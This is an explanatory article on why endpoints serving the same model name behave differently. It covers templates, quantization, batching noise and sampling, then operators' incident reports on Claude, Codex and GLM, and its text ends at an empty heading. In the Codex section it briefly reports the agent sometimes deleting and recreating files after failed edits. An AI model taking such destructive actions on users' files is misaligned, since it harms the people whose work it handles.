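# Same Model Name, Different Behaviour: Serving Faults, Quantization and Differences Between Hosts

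## How released weights become a running service

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists almost entirely of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own machines. Either way, few users ever handle the weights. They use a service run by a company that loads the weights onto its computers, surrounds them with software and sells access under the model's name. Two companies can start from the same files and end up with services that answer differently, and one company's service can answer differently on different days. This matters because developers and testers get exam scores and safety test results from one running copy with its own settings, and readers then associate the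 results with the model's name rather than with that copy.

A *host* is a company that sells access to a model, and an *endpoint* is one model offered by one host at one address. The *serving stack* is everything between the weights and the user. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) count the date as part of what a customer buys, because hosts change their stacks without changing the label. They studied traffic from the last quarter of 2025 on AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes requests among them. Of the 29 hosts listed there, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Across the sample, hosts were fairly similar in price but differed much more in speed, context length, supported protocols and error messages. Li and colleagues also separate the exact released weights (the checkpoint) from a named variant and from a whole model family, which many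 catalogues blur together.

### From a message to an answer

When a user types a question into a chat window, it becomes one message in a list, perhaps after a system message with standing instructions. But a language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. So the host's software first writes the whole conversation out as one text, with special control tokens to mark where each turn starts and who is speaking.

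A chat template sets how a conversation is formatted for the model. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* gives an example for Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. The template puts a start marker and a role name before each message and an end marker after it, then opens an assistant turn for the model to fill. In the example, it also writes an empty pair of thinking tags into that turn, so the model answers without reasoning first. Formats vary a good deal, and even two models descended from the same base model can need different ones, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates*.

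A wrong template produces no error message. The model still generates text, but from a kind of input it never saw in training. Hugging Face's blog post *Chat Templates* warns of "severe, silent performance degradation". The mistake can be very small. In *why prompt templates matter*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes a case where the template inserts a beginning-of-text token and a later step adds a second one. The prompt looks almost the same when printed. Copying the developer's template does not always settle which format is correct. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user compared the template in the repository of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with OpenAI's published specification and reported several mismatches, mostly around tool calls.

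Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the template also determines whether that reasoning stays in the conversation on later turns. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells hosts to remove the reasoning from past turns. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek keep all reasoning when the conversation involves tools and drop the old reasoning when it does not. A host that applies the same rule to every model will get one of these wrong. Even a careful host can fail to follow the V4 rule, because some agent programs pass tool results as user messages, and the template then may not recognise that the conversation involves tools.

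The amount of reasoning a model does is also a setting. For gpt-oss, it is a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: low". DeepSeek's highest mode adds a paragraph to the start of the system message telling the model to be as thorough as possible. The GLM-5 team's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* documents a parameter with two levels, "max" and "high", for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Any value other than "high", or no value at all, gives the maximum, so a customer who asks for "low" gets the most reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b at 50.4% with low effort and 92.5% with high, both without tools. Two endpoints with different defaults could show that gap even with identical weights and no faults.

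Next, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the *inference engine*, a program such as vLLM or SGLang, runs the forward pass. It converts the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers (36 in gpt-oss-120b). In each layer, every token draws on the tokens before it, and the engine stores the intermediate results for those earlier tokens in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them. The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has 128 sub-networks, and a small router picks four of them for each token, so each token uses only about 5.1 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters. The forward pass produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss's vocabulary, and these scores are used to choose the next token.

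Sampling turns the scores into a choice. If token *i* has logit ℓᵢ, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, so a lower temperature favours the leader, and at temperature 0 the engine simply takes the top score every time. Two filters can cut the list before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* highest scores. Top-p keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*; with *p* = 0.9 and temperature 1, the third token drops out, because the first two already reach 91%.

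*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that, to draw a token, most engines add a random number to each score (scaled by the temperature) and take the largest total. A seed determines the random numbers, so the same seed and scores produce the same token. If two runs with the same seed pick different tokens, the scores must have differed.

The chosen token joins the sequence and the engine runs again, repeating until the model emits an end marker or hits a limit. The output is a single stream containing reasoning, requests to outside software (tool calls) and the answer, which parsers then separate. A reasoning parser moves the reasoning into its own field, and a tool-call parser turns the requests into structured data that a program can act on. Each model needs its own parsers. DeepSeek-V4 writes tool calls in an XML-like format with a flag on each value to show whether it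 is plain text, while gpt-oss sorts its output into labelled channels. If the parser is built for a different format, a valid tool call reaches the customer as ordinary text, and the customer's program does nothing with it. The right parser isn't always obvious from the model's name. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs GLM-5.2 itself, it uses one parser called "glm45" and another called "glm47".

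Finally, the context window limits how much text the model can take in, and hosts usually cap the output as well. Developers list a context window of 131,072 tokens for gpt-oss and a million for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, but a host can offer less because long contexts use a lot of memory. Output caps are a particular problem for reasoning models. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, uses over 20,000 tokens of reasoning on an average AIME problem. An endpoint that capped output at 16,000 tokens would often cut the model off before it had written any answer, and a test would count those problems as the model's failures.

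### Who runs it

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can set all this up. The developer usually does, and sells access through its *first-party API*. In its model card, DeepSeek describes both this route and a second one, in which others deploy the open weights. Cloud platforms take the second route. Microsoft's catalogue has an entry for *gpt-oss-120b*, and Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers bring their own weights. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* tells those customers to supply any custom chat template as a file along with the weights, so they are partly responsible for serving the model correctly.

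Independent hosts compete on price and speed, and their launch commands show how many choices a host makes when serving a model. The vLLM commands in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* set the precision of the KV cache and the distribution of experts across chips. They also turn on a form of speculative decoding, in which a procedure that uses little compute guesses several tokens ahead (seven, in this case) and the full model checks the guesses. If implemented correctly, this check leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, but a bug in it could alter them.

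A *gateway* may also sit between customer and host, passing each request to one of several hosts. The customer may not notice when the host changes. Hugging Face runs a gateway, and according to its *How to use OpenAI gpt-oss*, the official OpenAI playground for the gpt-oss models uses the same infrastructure. Li and colleagues calculate that, compared with using the official service directly, routing would have cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8% in their sample and raised the average throughput of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. They add that this does not prove that the cheaper or faster hosts return answers of the same quality.

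Users of closed models have fewer hosts to choose from, because only the developer and perhaps a few partner clouds hold the weights. The serving machinery is the same, though, and can go wrong in the same ways.

### Number formats and quantization

Computers store each weight in a limited number of bits, and using fewer bits saves memory and speeds up computation. FP32, the traditional format, uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. BF16 uses 16 bits and keeps the range of FP32, but only two or three digits. By FP8, most hosts mean E4M3, an 8-bit format with one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. E2M1, a 4-bit floating-point format, can represent only 15 different values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

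*Quantization* means converting numbers to one of the smaller formats. The simplest version uses whole numbers and a shared scale. For example, the weights 0.70, −0.32 and 0.04 can be stored as 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7. A scale of 0.1 lets the largest weight fit. Dividing by the scale gives 7, −3.2 and 0.4, rounding gives 7, −3 and 0, and multiplying back gives 0.7, −0.3 and 0. The first weight is unchanged, the second is off by 0.02, and the third has become zero.

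The effect of this rounding depends on the inputs that the weights multiply. With inputs of 1, 2 and 5, the original weights give 0.70 − 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.26, and the quantized ones give 0.7 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.1. In a real layer, thousands of such errors add up and partly cancel. The errors also depend on the scale. If a fourth weight of 7.0 had shared the same scale, the scale would have been 1, and the other three weights would have been rounded to 1, 0 and 0. This is why modern formats give each small block of weights its own scale.

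MXFP4, the format OpenAI used for gpt-oss, stores 4-bit floating-point numbers with one 8-bit scale for every 32 of them. That is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, the figure in OpenAI's model card. In BF16, gpt-oss-120b would take about 234 gigabytes. Storing the experts, which hold nearly all the parameters, at 4.25 bits per weight and the rest at 16 bits reduces this to about 65 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

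A host can use smaller number formats for the weights, the KV cache and the activations, which are the numbers that flow through the network during a request. "W4A8", for example, means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. DeepSeek-V4 keeps most of its KV cache in FP8 and the small part that encodes token positions in BF16, which nearly halves the cache's size compared with using BF16 throughout. The phrase "a 4-bit model" therefore leaves unclear which numbers have four bits.

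A low-precision endpoint isn't necessarily degraded, because developers released several important models in low precision. OpenAI did the later stages of training on gpt-oss with the expert weights already in MXFP4 and, according to its README, ran all its evaluations in that format too. DeepSeek V4 Pro has its expert weights in 4 bits and its other parameters mostly in FP8. During the last phase of training, DeepSeek kept a full-precision master copy, rounded it to 4 bits for every forward pass, and applied the corrections to the master copy, so the model learned to work with the rounding. The format in which a model is released is called its *native precision*. An endpoint that runs gpt-oss-120b with 4-bit experts matches the release, and one that advertises 16 bits doesn't have more precise weights, because the released files don't contain the extra precision.

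GLM-5.2's developer published it in both BF16 and FP8, so a host can serve either and still be using an official release. A host that serves a 4-bit version departs from those releases. A third party made *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8* by reducing many of the weights to 4 bits, using a short set of sample texts to help choose the scales.

The same model name can also refer to different versions of a model. DeepSeek V4 Pro already had 4-bit expert weights, but AMD's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-MXFP4* requantizes them and also reduces the activations entering the experts to 4 bits. NVIDIA (2026) offers a version in a rival 4-bit format, NVFP4, made from DeepSeek's later "0813" release. A host could run either version and list it as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

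### Why the same request can give two answers

Even with identical weights and precision, the same request can produce different output on a second run. Sampling is one cause, but this also happens at temperature 0, where the engine always picks the highest-scoring token. The root cause is rounding in addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a toy format that keeps three digits, so that 1230 plus 23.4, which is 1253.4, has to be stored as 1250.

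In that format, the order of addition can change the result. Adding 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1230, because 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and the same happens with the second 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines added eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different results, all of them tiny, although the true total is zero.

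A graphics chip has many cores working in parallel, but a language model's forward pass usually has no step that depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that an engine changes the order of addition because the chip adds up the cores' results as they finish. Running the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gave exactly the same numbers each time.

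The cause they found is batching. A host processes many customers' requests together to use its chips efficiently. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum alone. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum into parts, gives them to different cores and adds the subtotals, which changes the grouping of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the last digits of one customer's scores depend on other customers' traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the group behind the SGLang engine, gives the same account. In mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in the batch can also affect which experts are chosen for a token.

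This usually has no visible effect. If the best token scores 20 and the runner-up 15, an error in the fourth digit cannot change their order. But if they score 20.001 and 20.000, a shift of 0.002 can reverse them, and the model continues from a different word. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to his place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but the difference could have mattered more if the near-tie had been between two approaches to a proof, or between calling a tool and not calling it.

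Engineers can remove this noise by writing software that adds in the same order at every batch size, though this usually slows the model down. DeepSeek did so for V4. This only guarantees matching results within one setup, because a different chip or software version may still round differently. Quantization errors are in the stored weights, so they alter the model slightly and in the same way for every request, while batching noise varies with the load. Two different answers to one question are therefore very weak evidence of anything about the hosts, and anyone comparing them needs many answers to tell a steady shift from noise.

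### What counts as the real model

An endpoint can be judged wrong only by comparison with a reference. The *reference weights* are the parameters the developer released or evaluated. A *reference deployment* is a running copy of those weights, set up according to the developer's instructions.

*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes how Artificial Analysis sets up a reference deployment of each model. The company rents or runs eight NVIDIA B200 chips, follows the settings that the model's developer and the engine's makers recommend, uses the highest recommended precision, and records the software versions and launch options. It runs gpt-oss-120b with MXFP4 experts and a BF16 KV cache, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 4-bit experts and an FP8 cache, and GLM-5.2 from the FP8 release, although a BF16 release exists. The choice for GLM-5.2 is defensible, but a tester who chose BF16 would have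 a slightly different reference.

There is no single correct output, even in principle. Karvonen and colleagues therefore specify the weights, precision, sampling settings and seed, and use several honest setups to define how much variation is acceptable. That seems the right approach, since outputs from every other brand of chip would look suspicious if compared with a single reference machine. Outsiders cannot build a reference deployment for a closed model because they do not have the weights.

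When an endpoint falls outside the acceptable range, the cause may be an *intended economy*, where the host knowingly picks a cheaper setting; a *configuration error*, such as a wrong template; a *software bug* in the engine or the surrounding code; or *model substitution*, where the host serves a different model, or an undisclosed altered version, under the advertised name. Disclosure distinguishes an economy from a substitution. Selling a 4-bit GLM-5.2 is an economy if the host labels it as 4-bit and a substitution if the host sells the same files as plain GLM-5.2, even though the outputs would be indistinguishable.

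| Layer | How two endpoints can differ | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A smaller, older or altered model under the advertised name | Substitution |
| Number format | Fewer bits than native for weights, activations or KV cache | Intended economy; substitution if the host hides altered weights |
| Engine | Wrong arithmetic, beyond ordinary rounding noise | Software bug |
| Chat template | Missing or doubled control tokens, wrong treatment of old reasoning | Configuration error |
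| Default settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, top-k, top-p | Configuration error or intended economy |
| Parsers | Tool calls or reasoning in the wrong field | Configuration error or software bug |
| Limits | Shorter context window, lower cap on output | Intended economy |
| Routing | Successive requests reach different hosts or machines | Intended economy or configuration error |

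## Operators' own reports of serving faults

A bug, a careless setting and a deliberate cost-saving measure can look identical to outsiders. Usually only the company running the service can tell them apart, because it has the code, deployment records and logs. A few developers have published accounts of faults in serving their own models, mostly after weeks of user complaints. The most detailed is from Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models, and covers faults in August and September 2025.

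### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic sells Claude through its own API and apps, through Amazon Bedrock and through Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs the models on NVIDIA's graphics chips, on Amazon's Trainium chips and on TPUs, which are Google's own AI chips. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so a single name such as "Claude Sonnet 4" covers several serving stacks. On 17 September 2025 the company explained the recent complaints in Sam McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). There had been three unrelated faults, which overlapped in time. (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Claude's large, medium and small models.)

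| Fault | Models | Began | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| TPU misconfiguration | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Over by 28 August for the Opus models; rollback on 2 September |
| Approximate top-k fault | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic | 25 or 26 August | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3), and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution; later a switch to exact top-k |

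The routing error lasted longest. Anthropic's routing system sent some ordinary short requests to servers it was preparing for a version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. This initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over machines, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. McAllister does not explain why a server configured for long contexts would answer short requests worse, so it is hard to judge how much worse the answers to misrouted requests were.

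The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. If the router had picked a server afresh for every message, a user who sent 100 messages at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8% would have had a 55% chance of at least one bad answer, but less than a 1% chance of four or more. With sticky routing, fewer people run into the fault, but it can affect a whole conversation for those who do. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Two colleagues could easily have given opposite but accurate accounts of the same model on the same afternoon.

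Customers' exposure to the faults also depended heavily on where they bought the model. On Bedrock, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic, and on Vertex AI they stayed below 0.0004%, or four in a million. The other two faults did not affect the cloud platforms. Cloud customers waited longer for the routing fix, which reached Vertex AI on 16 September and Bedrock on 18 September, according to a timeline on FAUN.dev. Still, at the end of August the developer's own service was the least reliable of the three places to get its model. People who compare hosts often use the first-party API as their standard, and this case is a reason to be careful in doing so.

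The TPU misconfiguration was easier to notice. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to its TPU servers, and an error in a performance optimisation then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) preserves a status notice that Anthropic posted on 29 August. In it, Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack for "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling" in Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and said Opus 4 had the same problem. The models and dates match those of the TPU misconfiguration, so this seems to have been the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 went on producing stray characters for about five days after Anthropic had rolled back the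 change for Opus 4.1.

### How the top-k fault worked

The top-k fault removed good tokens from the list of candidates, whereas the misconfiguration raised the probability of bad ones. The two are easy to confuse because both began on TPUs within about a day of each other and both produced strange words.

Anthropic uses top-p sampling for Claude, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, so the engine has to rank tokens by probability. Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips, which would have to exchange a lot of data to produce an exact ranking. The company therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which quickly finds the most probable tokens but may make mistakes near the bottom of the list. This is normally a sensible trade-off, because hardly anyone will notice if the operation misses a token with a probability of one in ten thousand.

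The fault started with a mismatch between number formats. The models compute their token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processors work natively in FP32, which keeps more digits. A setting that is on by default lets XLA, the compiler that translates programs into TPU instructions, convert some BF16 operations to FP32 because they run faster that way. So one step of the calculation could run in FP32 and the next in BF16, although the programmer had written both in BF16.

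A simplified example shows how mixing FP32 and BF16 can lose a token. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 values lie 0.125 apart, so a score of 20.05 rounds to 20. Suppose one step computes the top score in FP32 as 20.05. The next step keeps only the tokens that reach that score, but it reads the scores in BF16, where the best token has only 20, so that token is dropped. Anthropic's code was more complicated, but it failed in a similar way because different operations identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. The program would have worked if every step had used the same lower precision.

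In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they deployed a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

The workaround had been hiding a worse fault in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. It dropped the most likely tokens, although its errors were supposed to affect only the least likely ones.

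A model that has just written "The capital of France is" might give "Paris" a probability of 97%, another word 1%, and a handful of others the remaining 2%. If "Paris" never makes it onto the candidate list, the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, and the word that had 1% now has about 33%. No setting available to the user can fix this, because even at temperature 0 the engine picks the most probable word on the list, and "Paris" is not on it.

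Because batch sizes vary with traffic, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back anyway.

Meanwhile, the engineers found that exact top-k was no longer nearly as slow as before. They switched to it and moved some more operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. They also began working with the XLA team on the compiler. McAllister adds that the corrected version may behave slightly differently near the top-p threshold, and that some users may want to adjust their top-p values.

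### Why routine tests missed the faults

A routing mistake can be easy to notice when it makes requests fail. On 24 June 2025 an incorrect network rule at OpenAI sent a large share of chat requests to the wrong backend service. According to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025), most requests to that address failed, and engineers removed the rule within 13 minutes. Anthropic's routing error lasted 30 days. It produced fluent answers that were somewhat worse than they should have been, instead of errors that any monitoring system would count.

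To catch the second kind of fault, an operator has to measure the quality of answers, and a small share of bad answers is hard to detect. On a 500-question test where the healthy model scores 80%, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points from run to run. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, and we pessimistically assume that half of the answers that would have been right there turn out wrong, the expected score falls by 0.32 points. Detecting that drop by comparing two independent samples would take roughly 245,000 questions in each. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the expected drop is 6.4 points. The 500-question test would probably reveal this, but only if somebody ran it during the bad hours and through the same router that customers used.

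That last condition was a large part of the problem, because Anthropic ran regular evaluations on its systems but not continuously on the live production service. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server would not detect a router that sends customers' requests elsewhere. Tests could also miss the top-k fault, because they would have needed the right batch sizes to trigger it.

The benchmarks could also miss errors because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. One wrong token in a long chain of reasoning may leave the final answer intact, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer records a success, while a person watching the model work sees the mistake. Anthropic's safety evaluations were among the tests that did not detect the degradation, which matters for any safety claim that depends on them.

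Users' complaints reflected real faults, but Anthropic had trouble interpreting them. It could not at first distinguish the early reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports contradicted one another. To protect customers, Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which kept engineers from examining the failures they needed to reproduce. Anthropic did not immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change, because it had no systematic way to compare online complaints with its record of recent changes.

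Anthropic then developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. The character check would have caught the TPU misconfiguration quickly, but it would not have caught the routing error and would probably have helped little with the top-k fault, because the wrong token there could be an ordinary English word.

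### Did Anthropic lower quality to save computing power?

Many customers of AI services suspect that the operator quietly gives them a worse model when demand is high. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), posted on the blog I Like Kill Nerds on 9 September, noted that the decline overlapped with a tightening of usage limits on 28 August. It suggested that Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and then scrambled to patch the problems that followed, or had deliberately degraded quality to manage load and lied about it. In its September report, Anthropic denied deliberately degrading quality: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

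The details mostly support Anthropic's account. A cheaper model would not put Thai characters in English answers, and a company trying to save computing power would gain little from degrading 0.8% of the requests to one model. It would use a smaller number format or less reasoning for everyone. The faults also appeared just after identifiable changes and, in the cases Anthropic could check, went away when it reversed them. But nearly everything in the report comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

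The denial also covers only what the company chose to do, and demand can affect quality without anyone choosing it. The top-k fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, which vary with traffic, and the routing error grew twentyfold because Anthropic changed how it distributed load. A user who noticed that Claude was worse at certain times of day could therefore have been right, even though nobody had lowered its quality on purpose. Work on performance also played a part, since approximate top-k existed to save time and the misconfiguration broke a performance optimisation. Anthropic did not deliberately trade quality for speed here, but it repeatedly changed the stack to make it faster, and each such change carries some risk.

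Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, remarked when the August notice appeared that complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. He also noted that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Customers cannot directly verify that promise, and it would not have helped them here, because none of the three faults changed the weights. But outsiders can check parts of the report against saved records. If the report is right, logs from the last week of August should contain stray foreign characters in answers from Anthropic's own API and none in answers from Bedrock. If a customer sent identical prompts to both that week, the answers should show a gap in quality that closes in September.

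Customers cannot see the share of misrouted requests, the batch sizes or the reasons for a change. I Like Kill Nerds demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days later, Anthropic published the routing percentages and many of the rollout dates, but not the change logs. Operators usually disclose less than this, but readers still cannot verify the numbers.

### The Claude Code report of April 2026

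Seven months later Anthropic published a second report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again identified three causes. Complaints had again been building for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that power users were cancelling subscriptions, that some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. This time Anthropic placed all three causes in the product around the model. It said that the API was not affected and that it had immediately been able to confirm that the inference layer was not affected either. Customers who called the API from their own programs should therefore have noticed nothing.

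One cause was a change on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change, which had affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made the change deliberately and explained it in the product at the time. By contrast, when an endpoint fails to apply the effort a customer requests, as Microsoft's Azure did with gpt-oss-120b, the host is at fault.

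Another cause was a bug in how Claude Code managed a conversation's history. Normally the program sends Claude's earlier reasoning back with every turn, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. After a long pause, the servers no longer hold the processed conversation in their cache, and reprocessing all of it takes time and costs money. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to drop old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, after such a break, every later request had the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept working but lost track of its reasons, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Each shortened request also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

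It fixed the bug, which again affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on 10 April. The API had handled Claude Code's requests exactly as specified, but the damage closely resembled that of a chat template that discards reasoning it should keep. A user could not have told the two apart.

The remaining cause was an instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction, which had also been given to Sonnet 4.6, on 20 April.

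Willison (2026) correctly concluded that the complaints had been justified and the models were not to blame. "The model got worse" is still a fair description of what a Claude Code user experienced, since most users only use the model through the product. But the April report shows that a coding agent can get worse when the model is not at fault. A drop in the agent's quality is therefore weak evidence that the served model differs from its reference weights, and somebody has to test the endpoint separately to find out.

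Testing failed in much the same way as in 2025. The history bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most sessions of the command-line program, even in the public builds that Anthropic tested. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards it had its own models review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to evaluate every change to the system prompt on each model, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce the models' intelligence.

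An outsider may have documented Claude Code's problems extensively before Anthropic published anything. *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, a blog post by Rentier Digital, credits AMD's AI director with an audit of 6,852 sessions, filed on 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic's report. The post's claim that AMD caught the problem first is too strong, since Anthropic says it began investigating in early March. A coding agent leaves detailed logs on the customer's side, and with thousands of sessions a customer can show that behaviour changed and roughly when, but identifying the layer responsible required access to Anthropic's code.

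### OpenAI's inquiry into Codex

OpenAI investigated its coding agent, Codex, in the autumn of 2025. Complaints had increased around the launch of the model gpt-5-codex on 15 September, although the company saw no sign of a problem in its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published on 31 October on behalf of the Codex team, reported several small faults in different layers and changes in how people used the tool, but no single large fault.

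The OpenAI team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. This dealt directly with the difficulty Anthropic had in connecting complaints with machines. All OpenAI staff moved to the same setup as outside users. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn experimental code on for some traffic, to reduce the number of possible explanations. They also trained statistical models to predict whether users kept using Codex from one hour to the next, using inputs that included the hardware, serving cluster, software version and time of day.

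OpenAI's evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly poorer performance on some older machines. Its models of user retention gave this some support, so OpenAI took those machines out of service. Retention alone would be weak evidence, because people also leave when a service is slow, but together with the evaluations it is a fairly good sign that the same model performed slightly worse on some chips than on others. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference.

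The other serving fault was in constrained sampling, a technique that forces output into a required format by ruling out tokens that would break it. A bug in OpenAI's version produced sequences of tokens unlike any the model had seen in training, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In the published example, an English explanation of some code turns into Korean. OpenAI estimated that this affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

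Anthropic's TPU misconfiguration had produced nearly the same symptom for a different reason. In Anthropic's case, an error in the computation made the probabilities wrong. In Codex, the bug led the model into unfamiliar text, and the model continued from that text. Foreign characters in an answer therefore strongly suggest a fault, but they do little to identify its cause.

Other findings lay outside the serving stack. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex asks the model to summarise it and starts again from the summary. More sessions were doing this over time, and evaluations confirmed that quality fell with each repetition. The model also sometimes deleted and recreated files after failing to edit them, which OpenAI meant to correct in later models. The team compared the tokens that the API had sent to the engine over several months and found two extra newline characters around the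 tool description, but its analysis showed no effect on performance.

Even OpenAI's inquiry missed a fault in the Codex command-line program. Johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* dates the fault's first release to 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Johnzfitch, an outside developer, reported it on 8 January 2026 with a root cause and a way to reproduce it, and dates the fix to the following day. OpenAI's engineers had run evaluations on every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, which introduced the faulty code. This was not a serving fault, because the software ran on the user's machine, but it shows that an operator's honest report of finding no large problem can be incomplete.

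Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, also known as Zhipu AI, described its own problems in a post called "Scaling Pain", which TraeAI's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates to 30 April 2026. A news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, reports that GLM-5 produced garbled output, repetition and rare characters on complex coding-agent tasks. It links these anomalies to high load on infrastructure that processes hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day. If the link holds, GLM-5 is another case in which heavy demand unintentionally made answers worse.

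### What incident reports can establish

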